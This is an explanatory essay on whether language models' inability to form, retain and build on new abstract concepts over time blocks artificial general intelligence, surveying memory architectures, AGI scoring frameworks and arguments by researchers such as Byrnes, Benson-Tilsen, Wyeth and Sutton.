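# Is artificial general intelligence blocked by an inability to sustain abstract ideas over time?

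## What would it mean for a machine to sustain an abstract idea?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches a capable adult across the full range of cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, though. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, instead counts a system as AGI if it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The leading candidates today are large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece after training on enormous amounts of text.

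Some researchers argue that language models lack an ability that general intelligence needs. A mathematician or an engineer can form a new idea, remember it for months, and build other ideas on it. On this view, a language model cannot do this because it retains nothing it works out during use. The argument has no standard statement, and people have made parts of it separately, some about memory and learning on the job and others about inventing concepts. One part can be right while another is wrong, so it helps to define the ability first.

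### Forming, keeping, applying, building

An abstract concept, such as "inverse function" or "matrix", is an idea that applies to many cases and can be part of further ideas. A student who learns about matrices and later about eigenvectors has to do four things, and she can fail at any of them separately.

A student first learns about matrices as grids of numbers, with a rule for multiplying a grid by a list of numbers (a vector) to get another list. At this stage she knows only a procedure. She forms the concept when she sees that rotating, stretching and reflecting a picture are all the same kind of operation, and that a grid of numbers can describe each of them. After the summer holidays, she either still has the concept or needs the lesson again.

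Suppose she has kept it. Her biology teacher describes birds on two islands: every year a fifth of the birds on the first island move to the second, and a tenth of the birds on the second move to the first. Nobody mentions matrices. If she writes the migration down as

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

she has applied the concept to a case that looks nothing like the ones she learned it from.

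Eigenvectors come next. Multiplying a vector by a matrix $A$ usually changes its direction. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector $v$ that stays on the same line, so that $Av = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$. For the birds, $v = (1, 2)$ is an eigenvector with $\lambda = 1$, so if the second island has twice as many birds as the first, the numbers stay the same every year. The definition is short, but it treats the whole matrix as a single object with its own properties, so it is useless to someone who still has to think about rows and columns. Building on a concept means using it as part of another, as she does here with matrices and will do with eigenvectors when she gets to quantum mechanics.

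Many real students can do some of this but not the rest. One student crams for the exam and forgets everything by autumn, while another can recite the definition years later but never thinks to apply it to birds. We can learn little about one of these failures from a test that detects the other.

The example needs adjusting for a machine, because a language model can already explain eigenvectors after training on a great deal of linear algebra. The dispute is about ideas that were absent from the training material, such as one that came out of a user's project last week or one that nobody has had yet. What happens to such an idea depends on where the machine can store it.

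### Where a language model can put something new

A language model is basically a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this across a vast quantity of text. Developers then usually train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers. After that they release the model and stop changing the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by Transformer (the news publication, not the network design), points out that a user's praise for a model's answer doesn't change its weights.

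The model generates text by running a forward pass for each new token. The tokens of the text enter as vectors, each layer mixes information between them and sends the result to the next layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs another pass. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later passes can reuse them. A single pass can take only as many sequential steps as the network has layers, which limits how much computation can happen between one token and the next.

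*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) divides the memory of AI agents, which are models that software allows to act over many steps, into internal and external kinds. For sustaining an idea, how long memory lasts matters as much as where it is kept, and there are three stores with different lifetimes.

Knowledge in the weights lasts as long as the model does, and the model needs no lookup to use it. Its knowledge of matrices and eigenvectors is stored this way. Adding new knowledge is difficult because it takes a training run, usually with many examples, and new training can damage what the model learned before, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

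The context window is the text that the model can read at once, including the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the model's own working. A good model given a page of unfamiliar notation in the window can use it correctly in its next line. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. Transformer reports that several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens. But the window is temporary, and *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a design for AI agents, treats the record of a session as an ephemeral log whose size the window limits. An idea from last month affects the output only if something puts it back into the window.

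External memory, meaning notes, files and databases outside the model, can last indefinitely. The Auton design keeps separate compartments for facts, compressed records of past episodes, and plans that worked. In one sample record, a data-processing tool ran out of memory on a five-gigabyte file and a different tool solved the problem. The weak point of external memory is access, because a note has no effect until it enters the context window. The agent has to find the right note at the right moment and interpret it afresh. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a memory system with perfect recall of its stored facts can still fail if it retrieves irrelevant material or overloads the window.

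Transformer compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The comparison somewhat understates the usefulness of notes, which working mathematicians could not do without. But it correctly suggests that reading that one understood something last month is different from understanding it now.

The student's brain both learns an idea quickly and retains it for a long time. The closest a machine could come would be to move what it has worked out in the context window into its weights, a step called consolidation. Models that companies release with frozen weights do not do this on their own.

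### The human standard

People can hold only a few things in mind at once. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, rate current models' working memory for text as comparable with a human's, "if not far superior". Any advantage people have must therefore come from what happens to an idea after it has been held in working memory.

The best-known account of how the brain draws general knowledge from individual experiences is the theory of complementary learning systems, which the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues set out in 1995. It proposes that the brain has a fast learning system and a slow one. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records a new experience after a single exposure. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes gradually over many exposures and learns the general pattern behind them. This division protects existing knowledge,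 because a single network that changed quickly enough to record one afternoon would overwrite much of what it had already stored.

*Position* (Park, 2026), a paper about what AI designers might learn from the hippocampus, describes the fast side in more detail. In one region of the hippocampus, only a few neurons respond to any given event, which keeps the traces of similar events separate. The next region links those neurons, so that a fragment of the experience can later bring back the whole. An output region passes the result to the cortex, where a lasting memory can form. In the student's case, the hippocampus would hold Thursday's lesson, and the cortex would hold the concept after enough lessons and exercises.

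Brain anatomy is a good source of design ideas but rather weak evidence about what a machine cannot do, because careful writers can match the same program to different parts of the brain. Transformer likens the training of language models to the slow neocortex, finds nothing in the model that does the job of the hippocampus, and concludes that the model cannot keep learning. But a context window does take in a new fact at one reading, which is a large part of that job, so one could equally say that the missing piece is the transfer of information from the context window to the weights. Park instead likens training to the basal ganglia, deep structures that build habits through repetition and reward.

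Human retention is also patchier than the comparison suggests. Transformer's own reporter passed calculus twelve years ago and expects to fail a quiz on it today. In 1991, the psychologists Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall tested adults on the algebra they had learned at school. Those who had gone on to calculus or beyond had lost little of it decades later, while those who had done equally well at school but stopped there had lost most of it. People had chosen their own courses, so a liking for mathematics may explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that people retain a concept such as algebra partly by building on it.

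People seldom do any of this alone. The student had a teacher, a textbook and an exercise book. Millions of people have learned what an eigenvector is from someone else, but very few helped invent the idea. Almost every adult would fail a test that required them to invent a major concept unaided and without notes. Since the standard for AGI is a capable adult, it is fairer to compare the machine with people who learn concepts than with people who invent them. The comparison with inventors matters for a different question, whether AI can do original science.

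### How tests of AGI treat the matter

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to quantify the gap. It has more than thirty authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it bases its framework on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on test scores. The framework covers ten abilities worth ten points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. It has no fixed dataset, only task descriptions with examples that anyone can try on a model by hand.

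| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| **Long-term memory storage** | **0** | **0** |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

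Long-term memory storage is the only category in which GPT-5 scores zero. The framework defines it as the ability to acquire, consolidate and store new information from recent experience. It assigns 4 points to linking things together, 3 to remembering the gist and 3 to remembering word for word. A tester might ask the model for an address from earlier in the day, a summary of the ending of yesterday's novel draft, or a balance sheet in the format they agreed on that week.

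These tests mostly measure whether a model keeps what it has learned, and to a small extent whether it can apply it. Forming a concept comes closest to the induction tasks under on-the-spot reasoning, where the model has to find the rule behind some examples, and GPT-5 earned two points out of four on those. The list has no test in which a tester teaches the model a new concept and checks a month later what it can build on it. The zero is therefore evidence about only one of the student's four achievements. A system that stored accurate records of its past sessions might earn most of the ten points and still never get from matrices to eigenvectors.

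The zero also appears only because of how the abilities were divided. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, the psychologists' list has a single ability covering both storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues split in two. Without the split, GPT-5 would score 4 points out of 20 on the combined ability, and there would be no zero. The split seems right for machines, which can retrieve an enormous amount that they learned in training but store almost nothing afterwards. Storage and retrieval are more closely linked in people.

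Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate the objection that long context windows are enough. They call relying on them a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest a real solution might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the weights as experience comes in. They add that a system with 90 points overall and none for storage would still have a form of amnesia.

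The zero is open to question. *Continual Learning*, an essay sympathetic to the framework, says the framework's creators give little detail on how they scored each ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a deeper worry, that it is an open question whether a test adapted from humans measures the same property in a machine and whether the memory conditions are comparable. For example, a bare model with an empty context window cannot produce yesterday's grocery list, but the same model may well do so inside a product that saves notes about its user.

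Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the domain scores and objects to adding them up, since a plain average lets brilliance in mathematics pay for a missing memory. Fourati uses the generalized mean instead,

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p},$$

where the $s_i$ are the $n$ domain scores and $p$ sets how far a strength may make up for a weakness. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the lowest scores count for more; the formula turns into the geometric mean at $p = 0$ and the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. Averaging the result over that whole range takes GPT-5 from 58% to 24% and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati starts GPT-5 one point above the total of 57.)

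Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its single score of zero. Means of this kind collapse when any score is zero, so Fourati substitutes a floor of one-millionth, and the result is very sensitive to that choice. With a floor of 1%, the same scores would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of nearly 40% instead of 16%. The 24% figure therefore means little, but the complaint behind it is sound. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede it when they recommend reporting a system's whole profile alongside the total.

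Fourati's figures involve no new tests of any model, and the original scores are getting old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd guessed, without testing it, that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, inside a harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, manages its context and keeps its notes. In September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The storage score of zero describes GPT-5 in 2025 and may not hold for the best systems of late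 2026.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, divides the ability more usefully. It lists ten faculties and separates learning from memory. Learning is acquiring something new, and it includes concept formation, which means extracting the key features of objects and events to form a category. Memory is maintaining what has been acquired. A system has a learning failure if it recalls old facts perfectly but cannot update them, and a memory failure if it takes in a new fact and later loses it. This matches the distinction between forming an idea and keeping it. However, the framework's six kinds of learning do not include a separate entry for the step from matrices to eigenvectors.

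Burnell and colleagues report no scores, only profiles of hypothetical systems, and they say that good benchmarks for learning are still missing. Tests of agent memory don't fill this gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the five capabilities that LongMemEval, one such test, covers: extracting facts, combining them across sessions, tracking when things were true, updating them, and admitting ignorance. All five concern what somebody said. Someone could build a good test of concept-building over months, but none of these frameworks contains one.

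Burnell and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the system as a whole. They acknowledge drawbacks. Crediting a system for what it does with tools is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator, and if the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its searching. At a minimum, they say, the human comparison group should get the same tools. A machine that can use its files should therefore be compared with a student who can use her exercise book.

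### Three claims of different strength

"AI cannot sustain an abstract idea" can mean that no machine could ever do it, that present methods cannot do it, or that present systems do it badly. People confuse these meanings, and often use evidence for the third to support a conclusion that only the first would justify.

Anyone who claims that no machine could ever sustain an abstract idea has to explain what the brain does that no artificial system could copy. A low score for GPT-5 does not help explain this. None of the works above defends the claim.

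The claim that present systems do it badly is much easier to support. Todd thinks AI is still worse than almost all humans at learning from experience that runs past about a week's worth of context. Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott agree that the gap is real and call it the most uncertain of all those they examine. They think closing it will take more than ordinary engineering, but probably less than a paradigm shift on the scale of the original language models. They expect an advance comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. *Continual Learning* concludes from the same score of zero that forecasting is impossible, because there is no trend to extend. The essay is right that two models with a score of zero do not make a trend, but that counts against confident pessimism as much as against Khoja and Hiscott's optimism.

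Park's paper makes the claim about present methods. It argues that training a language model produces something like habit, and that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning need an explicit memory that this kind of training cannot supply by itself. Park sets out requirements for building such a memory, and does not say that machines are incapable of sustaining an abstract idea. It is hard to decide what counts as a present method. If the term means a frozen network and its context window, the claim is fairly plausible but narrow, since developers already attach notes and databases to their models. If it also includes what engineers now build around the network, the claim is much stronger, and a single existing system that formed a concept and built on it months later would refute it.

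## Why do some researchers think current systems cannot do it?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that people are useful at work largely because they get better at the job by examining their mistakes and picking up small efficiencies. A language model cannot improve in this way because it starts every session unchanged by earlier ones. Patel concluded that it could not take over most office jobs, however well it reasons.

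Patel draws on his own experience of writing essays with a model, passage by passage. The model's first suggestions are bad, and he rewrites them. After about four paragraphs, it has seen enough of his rewriting to suggest something good, but it loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends. Patel therefore accepts that a model can form an idea and apply it within a session, but argues that it cannot build on the idea later because it does not keep it.

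Patel found that notes help less than they should because they leave out too much. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses a long session into a summary to save space. Afterwards it often undid an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it. He compares this to teaching someone the saxophone through a long written summary of what other players have learned.

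The saxophone analogy fits abstract ideas poorly. Playing the saxophone depends on breath and finger movements that are hard to describe in words, whereas an eigenvector has a one-line definition that mathematicians have passed on in writing for generations. A better summary would also have preserved the lost improvement. The argument works best for knowledge that people find hard to put into words, such as a feel for what a client wants. Patel also did not think the problem was permanent, and he put even odds on AI learning on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

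### Storing facts and gaining knowledge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks that a model with perfect notes would still fall short. He complained in 2026 that people who work on language models treat the problem as losing track of information, so they propose longer context windows and better notes. He worries more that models fail to build knowledge, meaning new ways of thinking about a subject. A fifteen-year-old can become a world expert after twenty years in a field, but no set of notes could replace that experience.

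Byrnes's example of real learning is a system like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It started with random weights and adjusted them as it played against itself, without expert games to copy, and its later learning built on its earlier learning. One commenter asked about an agent that saves a user's favourite colour in a database and can always look it up. Byrnes said that this was definitely not what he meant. The commenter objected that such a database could eventually hold a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes thinks the textbooks would help only if the model could understand them.

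He illustrates the point with a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Suppose someone sealed a country of human geniuses in a data centre for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in. When the doors opened, there would be entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes doubts that language models with frozen weights could do the same:

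1. A century of original work would lead to fields very unlike anything in the models' training data.
2. The models would have to understand, criticise and extend those fields using only the text in their context windows.
3. A model with frozen weights cannot do this for a field that is unlike its training data.
4. Longer context windows are therefore not enough to produce a country of geniuses.

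Byrnes denies that models can build on new ideas over long periods or form ideas far from what they were trained on. He accepts that they can keep text. He also accepts that future models might match what the geniuses could do in one minute, because in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Byrnes supports mainly with another thought experiment, about a model whose first exposure to linear algebra is in its context window. The sealed-room scenario also overlooks that a data centre is full of the hardware developers use for training, so models with access to it could train successors on their own results. A hundred years of stagnation therefore does not follow, although this would not refute Byrnes's conclusion about context windows, since the learning would take place in the weights.

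### Copying a learner

Language models start out by imitating the people who wrote their training text. Byrnes argues that even a good imitation of people would not include the way people learn. His example is the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

In 2013, DeepMind introduced the deep Q network, a program that learns such games by trial and error. For each screen $s$ and each possible move $a$, the network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the points it can expect from then on. Suppose the move earns $r$ points and leads to a new screen $s'$. The training code then adjusts the weights to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to

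$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the points just earned plus the best estimate from the new screen. The number $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, so distant points count for less. The network plays at random to begin with and gets steadily better over a million or so updates.

Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained to predict the deep Q network's moves throughout that network's training, from beginner to expert. If the transformer's weights are then frozen and it plays the game itself, it might be able to play like the deep Q network at a particular stage. Byrnes argues that it cannot keep improving as the deep Q network did, because the deep Q network improved by changing its weights, and the transformer would have to get the same result without changing its own.

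An ideal imitator could learn to reproduce a deep Q network's learning process. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no real computer can run, treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of the data. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that simpler explanations count for more, and drops programs that make wrong predictions. The deep Q network together with its learning rule is one of these programs, so the method will settle on it given enough data. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the functions that a transformer can compute with fixed weights. If the learning process is not in that set, more data will only lead to the closest substitute.

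Byrnes applies this to an ordinary person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. It cannot imitate the month of learning, at least not in a way that would extend to someone who spends years creating a field absent from the training data.

However, fixed weights alone do not rule out learning. A computer's processor stays the same while it trains a network, and only the contents of its memory change. A transformer with fixed weights also has memory that changes, which consists of its text and its key-value cache. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of other programs learning, and reported that it could then improve at new tasks with its weights fixed. The tasks were small, and Byrnes is hesitant to take the result at face value.

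The disagreement is therefore largely about scale. It is unclear whether text and a cache can replace millions of weight changes, or whether training would ever produce weights that use them that way. Byrnes thinks not, even if the model writes out its reasoning over 10,000 forward passes, because running one large learning algorithm already takes so much compute that nobody could run the huge number needed to find the right one.

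Byrnes does not conclude that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence. A developer could write code that gathers what a model has worked out and trains the model on it, and he leaves open whether that would succeed. If it did, the learning would come from the training code and not from imitating people. Developers already train models by trial and error after the imitation stage, so the argument about imitators does not apply to everything a current model has learned. It still applies to the period after release, when the weights stay fixed.

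### Concepts that do not change

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks one obvious response, letting the weights keep changing, would not be enough. His *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) urged people to plan for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten. He defended similar doubts in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski.

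Benson-Tilsen believes that the partial concepts language models pick up from their data stay fixed, whereas people keep revising theirs. When the student who understands matrices discovers that $AB$ and $BA$ usually differ, she has to change her idea of multiplication. She may then realise that rotating a picture and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. Further training slowly gives a model more partial concepts, but mostly ones that were already in the data. Benson-Tilsen concludes that a continually trained model would know more without getting better at forming ideas. He therefore denies that models can form ideas or build on them, and he also doubts that they are good at applying the concepts they have.

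He thinks the people who disagree imagine how much worse they would think without any feedback from the world, and wrongly assume that a model would gain as much from getting it. A person benefits from feedback because she already has the mental machinery to use it, and a model might not.

Part of Benson-Tilsen's evidence is that models need far more text than any person reads. He sees this as a sign that they lack something people have, because whatever allows people to learn from so little may also allow them to invent. One could instead see it as a problem that more computing power will solve. Demski pointed out that researchers in the BabyLM challenge had trained models on roughly the amount of language a child hears, and had reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That suggests companies could reduce the amount of data if they tried. Benson-Tilsen objected that better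 results at a larger scale were still hypothetical.

It is difficult to say what would prove Benson-Tilsen wrong. He once proposed removing every mention of angular momentum, but not of momentum or rotation, from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could work with the idea after some examples. Another commenter expected that a reasoning model would soon notice that the quantity $\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{p}$ (position crossed with momentum) kept coming up. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not surprise him much and that his example had been confused. For instance, physicists had studied angular momentum in detail long before anyone defined the cross product, so it was unclear whether to remove the cross product too. He has since accepted that models may form some concepts in an impoverished way. He would be seriously alarmed only if he saw a model produce new concepts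 about as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate.

One commenter used to agree that weak concept learning was a big obstacle to AGI but changed his mind. He argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly. He thought a system that skilfully used the concepts already in books could do almost anything, including improve itself. If it needed a new concept, it could test candidates in simulations and retrain itself on the results. Benson-Tilsen answered that models don't use existing concepts skilfully either. He added that he was not calling weak concept learning an obstacle, and that he looks for the ability to learn concepts because it would be a sign of a dangerous system.

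Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Benson-Tilsen uses AGI to mean something that could change the world the way humanity did, which includes finding better ways to work things out. The commenter's reply is weak if AGI has to meet that standard, and much stronger if it only has to match a capable adult. But even an ordinary employee has to learn ideas that exist only inside her company, not in books.

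### Thinking with a fixed number of layers

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, reached a similar view in *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025). Language models know more than any person, but as he saw it, they had never done anything important in science or mathematics, so he inferred that they lacked some mental functions. He suspected that these included learning efficiently from context and learning continually between conversations, and that both depend on the ability to restructure knowledge in detail. He therefore doubted that current models could form abstract ideas or keep them, and he guessed that AGI was decades away.

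Wyeth originally blamed the way models predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. A commenter called hmys pointed out that a model can also use results from earlier tokens, which are stored in its key-value cache. Training rewards the model for making these results useful later, so it can prepare for text far beyond the next word. Wyeth agreed that this undermined an important part of his argument.

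A second commenter, williawa, then showed that some of the original point survives. Write $x_t^{(k)}$ for the model's result at token $t$ after layer $k$. Each result depends only on results from the layer below:

$$x_t^{(k)} = f_k\!\left(x_1^{(k-1)}, \dots, x_t^{(k-1)}\right).$$

Each step in a chain of computation moves up one layer, so the number of layers limits the number of steps, however long the text is. This limit is the model's serial depth. A longer text gives the model more results to use, but no more steps to build on them.

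A model can get around the limit by writing, because each new token starts another pass through its layers. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can have a chain of up to 100,000 steps. Demski commented on Wyeth's post that models that reason in writing are in some sense Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. So the number of layers does not stop a model from developing an idea at length, provided it can put the intermediate stages into words. Wyeth was still doubtful, because he did not think developers knew how to train models to reason towards a discovery.

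His evidence is now dated. He took the absence of GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling, but OpenAI released it six months later. Even at the time, Demski relayed a second-hand story about a chemist stuck on a synthesis until a language model suggested a fix that he could not find published anywhere. Another commenter, AnthonyC, noted that hardly any humans have made an important discovery, and that nobody had given a model the years of individual guidance that a young scientist gets. Wyeth replied that the failure to make discoveries was more surprising in a system with so much knowledge.

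He said he would abandon his view completely if an AI were the main contributor to a correct and reasonably novel paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. One such paper would not resolve the doubts of the mathematician Terence Tao, which are about whether AI builds on its own partial progress.

### A world too large for a fixed model

In 2024, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and error), and his former student Khurram Javed proposed the "big world hypothesis". *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes them as saying that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They argue that a small agent cannot store everything, so whatever it has learned is an approximation. The best approximation keeps changing with where the agent is and what it is doing, so an agent that stops learning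 will do worse than one that continues.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can store only one number, which it uses to predict tomorrow's reading on a dial. The dial alternates between $+1$ for 100 days and $-1$ for 100 days. The best fixed prediction is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every day. An agent that moves its number halfway towards each new reading has squared errors of 4, 1, ¼ and so on after each switch. These add up to about 5.3 over 100 days, or 0.05 a day. The agent that keeps learning therefore has an average squared error almost twenty times smaller with the same storage.

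*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) strengthens the idea by dropping the artificial limits that earlier work had imposed on an agent's computing power or energy. It points out that an agent inside a world is part of that world, so the world always has more capacity than the agent, no matter how big the model is.

Some researchers expect the opposite. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is roughly that as models improve, their internal pictures of the world become more alike and approach a single accurate one. If so, a model with broad enough training might handle new situations without learning anything more. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* compares the two hypotheses and says most people would accept the big world hypothesis for most real problems today. The disagreement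 is about whether that hypothesis will stay true as computing power grows.

Even if the world is too big, a language model does not necessarily have to change its weights. A frozen model with the last few days of readings in its context window would predict the dial very well. Sutton and Javed's argument is stronger when the relevant experience, such as years of work, is too large to fit in the window.

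An agent that constantly updates can still fail to sustain an idea. The agent with one number forgets the first 100 days completely during the next 100. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) say in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent must take in, retain and discard the right information. The big world hypothesis explains why a frozen model will fail to form and keep some of the ideas it needs, but not how any agent, human or artificial, should choose what to keep.

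Sutton and Javed do not think machines are incapable of this. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton believes that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable".

### Claims that no machine could do it

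In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the best-developed recent case that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, the living body in its surroundings, and nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system. They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

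Landgrebe and Smith's main reason is that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning the average over many cases can differ from what happens in one case over time. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, since $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But the wealth of a single gambler who keeps playing typically shrinks by about 5% a round, since $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.95$. Machine learning relies on averages over past examples, and good results on those examples guarantee good results on later cases only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition.

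The gamble shows that averages can mislead, but the calculation for the single gambler shows that it is also easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and say that real complex systems are different. Non-ergodicity therefore cannot show that artificial general intelligence is impossible without their further claim that mathematics will never capture those systems.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) disputes that claim in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* "We cannot model complex systems" could mean that no known method works, or that no method could ever work. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger statement but give evidence only for the weaker one. He compares this to concluding that nobody can get to the moon because no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any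 given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs by showing that such an algorithm would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no proof of that kind in their book.

Rapaport also asks why AGI would need a perfect model of the brain, when people get by with incomplete knowledge and make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith responded that they had never demanded perfection. They think science cannot model, to any degree of exactness, even a foraging parrot that solves a new problem at the first attempt. This response answers the objection about perfection, but it still describes what science can do now. It also assumes that engineers must be able to model intelligence before they can build it, although nobody had a mathematical theory of conversation when developers trained the first chatbots that could hold one.

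In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that a complex system would be uncomputable if someone knew its equations and starting conditions, only that nobody can find these out. They describe themselves as materialists. They predict that properly designed tests will show that machines cannot cope with material absent from their training, but they acknowledge that models still achieve results, though more modest ones, on tests designed to exclude material they were trained on.

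An older argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) develops a version by the physicist Roger Penrose. An experimenter gives a person the specification of a machine that supposedly computes all of that person's answers, then asks for an arithmetical statement that the person would assert as true if this were so. The aim is to show that the person can assert something the machine cannot. Turing had already replied, in a passage quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), that arguments of this type depend on a machine that never makes errors, which intelligence does not require.

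None of these arguments is specifically about sustaining ideas. Penrose's argument concerns which statements a mind can assert, and would apply equally to someone who forgot everything overnight. Landgrebe and Smith's would rule out general intelligence in any machine, however good its memory. A proof that machines cannot sustain ideas would have to be consistent with what ordinary software already does. Proof-checking programs store mathematical definitions for years and verify long chains of further definitions that people build on them. An impossibility proof would therefore have to show that machines cannot come up with the definitions themselves.

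## Can a model understand a new field that exists only in its context?

In Byrnes's thought experiment, developers train a language model from scratch on text that excludes linear algebra and everything built on it. They then put one or many linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, no matter how much it writes while trying.

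His reason is that the concepts of linear algebra are explained in terms of one another. For example, a textbook might state that a row operation on a matrix has the same effect as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. Someone who has never met these terms can't understand the sentence, and looking them up leads to more unfamiliar terms. A student overcomes this by studying the book for weeks. Her brain changes as she learns, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in September makes sense by November, and so do her own notes. Byrnes says that if she could send those notes back to herself in September, she would still need the weeks of study. A model with frozen weights can't change in this way, and Byrnes thinks that even the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who developed the algebra of matrices in the 1850s, wouldn't give it that understanding.

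The first chapter of a textbook usually needs only arithmetic, and each later chapter uses ideas from the earlier ones. A model that knows arithmetic could presumably follow the first chapter. If Byrnes is right, it should start having trouble in later chapters, when a new idea depends on another new idea, which depends on a third.

### How far one pass can get

Wyeth's critics pointed out that the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take in one forward pass. Byrnes applies this limit to concepts. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, which requires first understanding matrices, so these steps have to happen in order.

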